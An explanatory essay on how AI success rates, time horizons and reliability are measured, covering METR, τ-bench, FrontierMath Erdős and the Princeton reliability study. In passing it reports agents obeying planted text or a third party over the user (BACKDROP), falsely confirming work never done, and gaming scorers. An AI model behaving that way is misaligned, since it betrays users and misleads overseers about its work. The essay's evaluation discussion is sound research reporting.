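For some tasks, the success rate hardly matters once somebody has succeeded. An open mathematical problem needs only one correct proof.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and set AI systems to prove or disprove each one. One was the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a network of points joined by more than a certain number of edges must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved it in one of three attempts. The successful attempt took 20 hours and cost $363.

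A 33% success rate would be poor for a system that books flights, but the two failures don't weaken the proof. The number of attempts did affect whether the model found it. In the main benchmark run, each model got one attempt at each problem with a $300 budget, and GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. With more attempts and larger budgets, it resolved five at least once. It resolved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and the other two in one of three each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

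One success in many attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it. Suppose a system tries to prove a theorem 100 times, with a 5% chance of success each time. It will produce about five correct proofs and 95 wrong ones. If nobody can tell them apart, a mathematician who picks one at random has a 5% chance of getting a correct proof, the same as if the system had tried only once.

Adamczewski and Bloom solved this problem by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Their checker accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the statement they had set and assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Checking a candidate proof this way takes very little human effort, so a low success rate is tolerable.

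When a computer can't check an answer, recognising a success can take a lot of expert work. The First Proof project gave ten research problems to four AI systems, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of them. Establishing this took thirty experts, who reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), describes a website that catalogues Erdős's problems and has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number remain unchecked because no expert has volunteered, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to check them. Some of those problems may already have a correct solution that nobody has recognised.

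Translating a proof into Lean can also be a huge job. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, ran to 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original solution could cite.

Computer security resembles mathematics in that an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to work out what software does without seeing its source code. Defenders should plan for the higher figure when an attacker can retry.

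### Attempts that nobody reports

The main weakness of the once-achieved reading is that people often announce a success without saying how many attempts they made. Without that number, a success can be almost useless as evidence of a system's success rate. Suppose you are unsure whether a system succeeds 30% or 1% of the time. If it makes one attempt and succeeds, that result is 30 times as likely at the 30% rate as at the 1% rate. If it makes 500 attempts and its developer shows you one success, you learn almost nothing about which rate is right, because even at the 1% rate it had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

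Tao complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics has this problem, and that developers also tend to leave out computing costs and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

In August 2026, OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried a thousand problems in total, each solution cost up to $200,000, compared with up to $2,000 if it tried only those ten. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint.

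In the Erdős benchmark, the successful attempt at the Erdős–Sós conjecture cost $363, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five problems, or about $44,000 per resolved problem. Readers can calculate this average only because Epoch also published the failed attempts.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results. The company said its model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems in the release, or about 9% of those attempted. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems attempted.

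These percentages show how many problems the model solved, not how often it would solve the same problem again. To estimate that, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model made at each problem. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

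## Reliably achieved: a stated success rate and what it is a rate of

Most claims about reliability leave open what the success rate is a rate of. For example, if a forecasting question is about whether an AI will be able to fix software bugs "at least 50% of the time", that could mean half of the repeated attempts at one bug, half of the bugs in some collection, or half of the ways a user might describe the same bug. A system can meet one of these requirements but not another.

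### Two systems that both average 50%

Two hypothetical systems work on the same large set of tasks. One, the specialist, solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The other, the coin-flipper, has an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 50%, but their results differ greatly after eight attempts at each task.

| System | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | Tasks solved all eight times |
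|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

If a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing all eight attempts is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, and so is its chance of succeeding on all eight. Researchers write the share of tasks that a system solves on all k attempts as pass^k. This is stricter than pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

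If the requirement rises to 80%, neither system meets it over the whole set of tasks. Judged task by task, however, the specialist meets it on half of the tasks and the coin-flipper on none. A company that runs the same ten jobs every night would prefer the specialist, because the company could find out which jobs the specialist can do and give it those. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker would prefer the coin-flipper and let it retry. Someone with a new task, one attempt and no way to check the answer has no reason to prefer either.

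A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the specialist from the coin-flipper. With two attempts per task, the specialist gets the same result both times on every task, while the coin-flipper does so on about half.

The difference also affects how much a tester learns from repeated runs. Suppose the tester draws 100 tasks at random from a larger pool and runs each system eight times on every task. The coin-flipper's 800 results are independent, so its estimated success rate has a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of about 1.8 percentage points. The specialist gets the same result on all eight attempts at a task, so its 800 runs give no more information about its success rate than one run per task would, and the standard error is 5 points.

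### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known reliability figures for AI agents are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It then estimates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds at a given rate.

METR's January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. (For two times, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so one very slow person distorts it less than they would an ordinary average.) METR had no usable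 human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, although a separate METR note on the statistics puts the usual number at eight. Staff look for runs that gamed the scoring and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

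p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones. Fitting it means finding two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

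METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* when they came out. These imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has roughly a two in three chance of completing a one-hour task and a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task, so an agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

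GPT-5 is therefore able to do two-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. This gap is typical. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

### What the 50% is a rate of

Nguyen and Fithian formally define the 50% time horizon as the human task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The rate therefore covers tasks and attempts together, so the specialist and the coin-flipper could have the same horizon.

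METR's published results show that GPT-5 is much closer to the specialist than to the coin-flipper. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its runs therefore all had the same result on about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with the roughly 3% expected from a coin-flipper attempting each task six times.

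One trial of such a system is good evidence of how it will do on the same task again. Suppose that, of twelve tasks in that range, GPT-5 always solves four, never solves four, and solves the other four half the time. (The half is an assumption, since METR says only that the results varied.) On the first attempt it solves six tasks on average, the four it always solves and two of the four it sometimes solves. If it tries those six again, it should solve five. So a success on a task raises the chance of solving it again from 50% to about 83%, whereas the chance would stay at 50% if GPT-5 solved every task half the time.

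METR fits its standard curve as if every run were independent, despite this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the curves may still be right, because a curve can describe the average correctly without describing how runs cluster. One of their own models allows runs on the same task to be correlated.

### Why 50%, and why 80% is not a second measurement

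METR has practical reasons for measuring near a 50% success rate, where there are plenty of both successes and failures. At high success rates, the estimate depends on a few failures, and some of those may come from faulty tasks. If 5% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake, even a perfect agent can't score above 95%. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because the estimate would require many more tasks and be sensitive to broken ones.

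The choice of a 50% success rate does not indicate how reliable a useful system has to be. One of the original paper's main authors wrote on METR's site that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He considered the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon. For measuring a trend, using the same success rate for every model matters more than using one that meets a buyer's needs.

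Readers who want a stricter standard often use the 80% horizon, but METR gets it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The author described it as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't move separately. If a new model begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve may have to become shallower to fit those successes, which can make it drop below 80% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model is no worse at any task.

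METR demonstrated a related distortion with Claude Opus 4.6. The model occasionally failed very short tasks, where success is almost certain according to the curve, and those failures flattened its curve. An analyst changed the data so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

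Other reasonable curves reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and increase their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, the analyst hid one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the hidden results. Predictions were best when every model had the same slope. But if the slope is the same, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it adds nothing to a comparison between models. METR's observation that the 50% and 80% trends look alike therefore supports the trend less than two separate measurements would.

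Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better, and they questioned the shape of the curve. They let difficulty rise with human time in whatever way best fitted the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. And because a model's success rate can be nearly level between 2 and 30 minutes, requiring a slightly higher rate can cut its horizon from half an hour to a few minutes.

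### Error bars and the 16-hour limit

METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR note says its author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

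When METR (2026) added longer tasks to its suite in January, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval dropped from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite. A month later, the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide again, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the width to the benchmark being nearly saturated, with the best models solving most of it. She had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

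A few tasks can change the estimate a lot at this end of the scale. About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, and when the METR analyst left them out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The human times are uncertain too. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual professionals' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that it widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs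 from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is less uncertain than any single horizon.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its time horizon page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to show at what task length the strongest models' success rates fell. A forecasting question that depended on whether a model's horizon was 20 or 40 hours would have had no trustworthy answer.

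METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That headline doesn't include a success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the models fail about half of such tasks.

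Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The same rate on different tasks

A success rate also means little without a description of the tasks. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

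Even within research and software, the choice of tasks may matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the METR horizons estimated for comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those METR horizons were extrapolated from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they are far larger than the factor of five that usually separates METR's 50% and 80% horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Everyday work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and its results are harder to judge.

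### The same task under different conditions

An agent's success rate can also fall sharply when the task stays the same and only its surroundings change. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, September 2026) tested this with BACKDROP, a set of 618 tasks in simulated phone and web apps. Each task has a clean version and a version with up to four hazards, and the user's instruction and the correct result are the same in both. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has picked, and a contact emails to suggest a different one. That email is the first hazard. The others are text planted in a record to redirect the agent, a request to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve, and an error message that doesn't reveal whether an action went through.

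Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the hazards present. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 92.5% to 29.5%, and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 72.5%. If "able to" requires a 70% success rate, both models qualify in the clean version, but only GPT-6 Astra qualifies with the hazards.

Lia and Dipta wanted to know whether the models could no longer solve the tasks or had only become erratic. Thirteen of the models attempted each task four times, which gave each model a band whose floor is the share of tasks it solved on all four attempts and whose ceiling is the share it solved at least once. Lia and Dipta count a loss of capability when a model no longer solves a task on any attempt, and a loss of reliability when it still solves the task on some attempts but not all.

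The specialist's floor and ceiling would both be 50%, while four attempts would put the coin-flipper's floor at about 6% and ceiling at about 94%. GPT-5.6 Sol's band widened from 9 percentage points in the clean version to 27 with the hazards, so its results became less consistent. But its ceiling with the hazards was only 44%, less than half its result on a single clean attempt. All 13 models lost more capability than reliability, and for 12 of them the best of four attempts with hazards was still worse than one attempt without, so retrying would not have recovered most of the losses.

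Four attempts are too few to prove that a model can no longer do a task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about 41% of the time, and the split would count this as a loss of capability. With more attempts, some of these cases would be classified as losses of reliability instead.

"Capability" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for Harding and Sharadin, who count a model as able if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. By their standard, GPT-5.6 Sol could still be able to change a password while it obeys Michael. But it has lost the ability to do what the user asked when somebody else objects, which may be the ability that matters to a user with a busy inbox.

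The size of the losses depends on how Lia and Dipta built the hazards. Models lost 3.6% of their clean successes when planted text meant to redirect the agent arrived in an email, and 24.3% when it arrived in a text message. If a question specified only "in the presence of planted instructions", the success rate could still differ widely depending on whether the instructions came by email or text message.

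## Almost always achieved: 99% and above

Under the "almost always achieved" reading, a system is able to do a task if it succeeds on at least 99% of its attempts. Engineers describe rates this high by counting nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a system handled 10,000 refund requests a day for a shop, the shop would have about 1,000 mistakes to correct at a 90% success rate, 100 at 99% and 10 at 99.9%.

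### Succeeding on every attempt

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. They intended it for work such as customer service, where an agent has one chance with each customer and should treat the same request the same way every time.

In the test, the agent works for an imaginary shop or airline. It can look up and change records, and it must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer all the required information. Every attempt at a task starts from the same records and the same underlying request, but the customer's wording varies.

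To estimate pass^k, a tester makes n attempts at a task, counts the successes, c, and calculates

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible draws of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, if eight of ten attempts succeed and k is 5, 56 of the 252 possible draws contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks, as with pass@k. Raising the observed success rate to the power k would give 0.8^5, or 33%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, just as the similar shortcut underestimates pass@k.

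The best agent in the 2024 tests, which used GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task eight times in a row, was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and much worse on others.

Newer agents still score much lower when they have to repeat their successes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives results for some earlier models. The test inspects the records an agent leaves, because an agent may confirm work that it never did. In Microsoft's example, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has requested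 a quiet room, but the booking contains no such request.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 completed nearly twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Even a system with a 99% success rate on every task would complete only about 82% of them on all 20 attempts. A perfect record on one task also doesn't prove that a system is 99% reliable at it, because a system that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 straight successes.

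### How failures compound

Suppose a job has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

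A 100-step job that has to succeed 99% of the time needs a success rate of about 99.99% on each step. Question writers should specify whether the 99% applies to each step or to the whole job.

In a real job, an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. If it repairs half of its failed steps, the failure rate per step drops to 0.5%, and its chance of completing the 100-step job rises to 61%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured how success declines with task length, using ten models and 23,392 runs. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5% to 8.1%, while three of the strongest models completed at least 79.8% of the very long tasks. Length made little difference on one kind of work, extracting structured data, so a task that takes a person longer doesn't necessarily contain more steps at which an agent is likely to fail.

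### How many successes are enough

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and it never fails. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be p^n. Once p^n is 5% or less, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is above p. The same method works when one attempt fails, but reaching the same confidence then takes more attempts.

| Success rate to exceed | Attempts needed if none fail | Attempts needed if one fails |
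|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much testing to demonstrate. High scores on small tests are therefore weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which isn't enough for 95% confidence that it would solve more than 90% of similar problems. Reaching that confidence with one failure would take at least 46 problems.

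A system whose true success rate is exactly 99% meets the requirement but will usually fail the test, because it has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 attempts. Even a system with a true rate of 99.9% has about a one in four chance of failing. A question that requires 299 successes in a row will therefore probably resolve yes only if a system is considerably better than 99%.

The attempts also have to cover the range of tasks in the claim. For example, 300 successful bookings of the same flight are little evidence that an agent can handle refunds.

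This is one reason METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. A lead researcher on its original paper estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole January 2026 suite. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind of problem that the agent would fail at in actual use. The tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says would make it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

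### Broken tasks

A few broken tasks can keep even a perfect system from scoring 99%. The METR author notes that if scores on a benchmark level off at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon will be zero for every model. He says errors would have to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks for a benchmark to measure that horizon.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a broken task in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. The answer key requires $1,628, which includes reservations the customer wanted to cancel. The agent makes every change correctly but fails because it doesn't mention the wrong total.

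A team at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If correct work was marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed attempts, each at a different shop task, and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If a perfect agent always failed four of the 115 shop tasks because of such errors, it would score below 97%.

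Finding such errors takes a lot of reading, and AI can do some of it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared two human reviews of the airline tasks with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read the record of each failed attempt, the airline's policy and the answer key, then judged whether the agent or the task was at fault.

Broken tasks can also hide real failures. When a model scores 95% on a test with known errors, people may assume that the errors explain the missing 5%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove mistakes and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school maths problems.

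A test can also be too lenient. In τ-bench, an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Missed failures matter more at high success rates. If a system really fails 2% of the time and the test misses half of those failures, its measured success rate will be 99%.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University investigated whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used a second benchmark, τ-bench, but only the 26 airline tasks that had passed the Amazon team's checks.

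Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The researchers also tested the models with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats, and asked them how confident they were in their answers. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because a rare disaster could have little effect on an average.

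The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task it equals

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The researchers then average it over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The specialist, which always solves the same half of the tasks, would score 1. The coin-flipper, with a 50% chance on every attempt, would average 0.2, because five attempts sometimes come out lopsided by luck.

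An agent can therefore score well on outcome consistency by failing every time. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. According to the tracker, an earlier formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, quotes a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which comes from that earlier version. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

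Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer agents estimated their average chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

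Most models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. The tracker's ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96. At a ratio of 0.9, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time with the tester's wording would succeed 89% of the time with its users' wording. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run the wrong web search.

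These results don't show how close any agent is to a 99% success rate. The reliability score is separate from accuracy by design, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean an agent succeeds 87% of the time. Five attempts per task are also too few to detect rare failures. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which would make it look perfectly consistent.

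Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do. They also used only one agent setup (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) per benchmark, and another setup might produce quite different results. Temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The 15 models don't include GPT-6 Astra.

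### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction between reliability and capability disappears at 100% accuracy, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they argue that agents are far from that on realistic tasks. The most accurate agent on their tracker scored 80%. They also expect researchers to keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in consistency, as the specialist and the coin-flipper do.

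The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent succeeded 99% of the time on every task, its outcome consistency over five attempts would average about 0.97, even if its failures were random. People might tolerate a 1% failure rate without caring whether the failures were predictable. *New Paper* argues that when agents act on their own and the stakes are high, reliability stops being a concern only at a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%.

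They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such rates. A straight line through the agents' reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their data can't confirm this prediction.

A success rate also counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. A question based only on a 99% success rate would not distinguish a system whose remaining failures are a nuisance from one whose failures are disastrous.

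### Zero failures and human performance

No amount of testing can confirm that a system never fails. After n straight successes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 successes. More successes lower this limit but never to zero. A single failure disproves a claim that the system never fails, so if a question asks whether an AI will do something without ever failing, testing can only justify answering no.

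Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To confirm this through test flights alone, they would need about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which is equivalent to 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. They therefore also analyse how a system can fail and require critical software to behave the same way every time. Such analysis is harder for AI agents because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent may encounter.

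Human performance is a more practical standard, because people fail too. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but they might still fall short of 99%. Human results can also show the highest score a test allows. If careful experts score 97% and the other 3% of tasks turn out to be broken, an AI shouldn't be required to score above 97%.

The comparison is fair only if the people are trying to be reliable. METR's experts work for speed, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes successful experts about two hours, and many experts may not complete it. To find out how reliable people can be, testers would have to ask them to keep checking their work until they were very confident in it. For a fair comparison, they would have to give the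 AI the same instruction.

Even a fair comparison takes a lot of data when both success rates are high. If people succeed 98% of the time and an AI succeeds 99% of the time, testers need about 2,300 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

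## How the required success rate moves the forecast date

Time horizons have grown at a fairly steady pace, so a forecast that requires a higher success rate comes true later. The length of the delay depends on how much shorter the horizon is at the higher rate and how quickly horizons double.

### From task length to months

METR's figures from March 2025 give the simplest example. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked through them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%. Horizons were doubling every 212 days at 50% and every 213 days at 80%. A 15-minute horizon has to double twice to reach an hour, so whatever AI can do at a 50% success rate, it should be able to do at 80% about 14 months later. In general,

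delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / horizon at the required rate)

Suppose a question asks when AI will be able to do one-hour software tasks. At a 50% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet very nearly met the requirement when it came out in February 2025. At 80%, the formula gives April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 met that requirement by February 2026, since figures in METR's later analysis of its curves imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The actual delay was therefore a year at most, which is close to the estimate. This is only a rough check because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime.

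Some measurement errors don't affect the delay. If every recorded human time is too long by the same factor, both horizons are too long by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR publishes time horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates. To estimate the delay from requiring 99%, a forecaster needs a rule for how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

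Ord borrowed one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. For each minute of work (measured by how long a person would take), an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, which is why each isotope has a half-life. An agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, h. Its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, so for a task of length t,

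p = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

At an 80% success rate, the horizon is 0.32 × h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. This is because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³ chance, or about 51%, of completing all three. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' worth.

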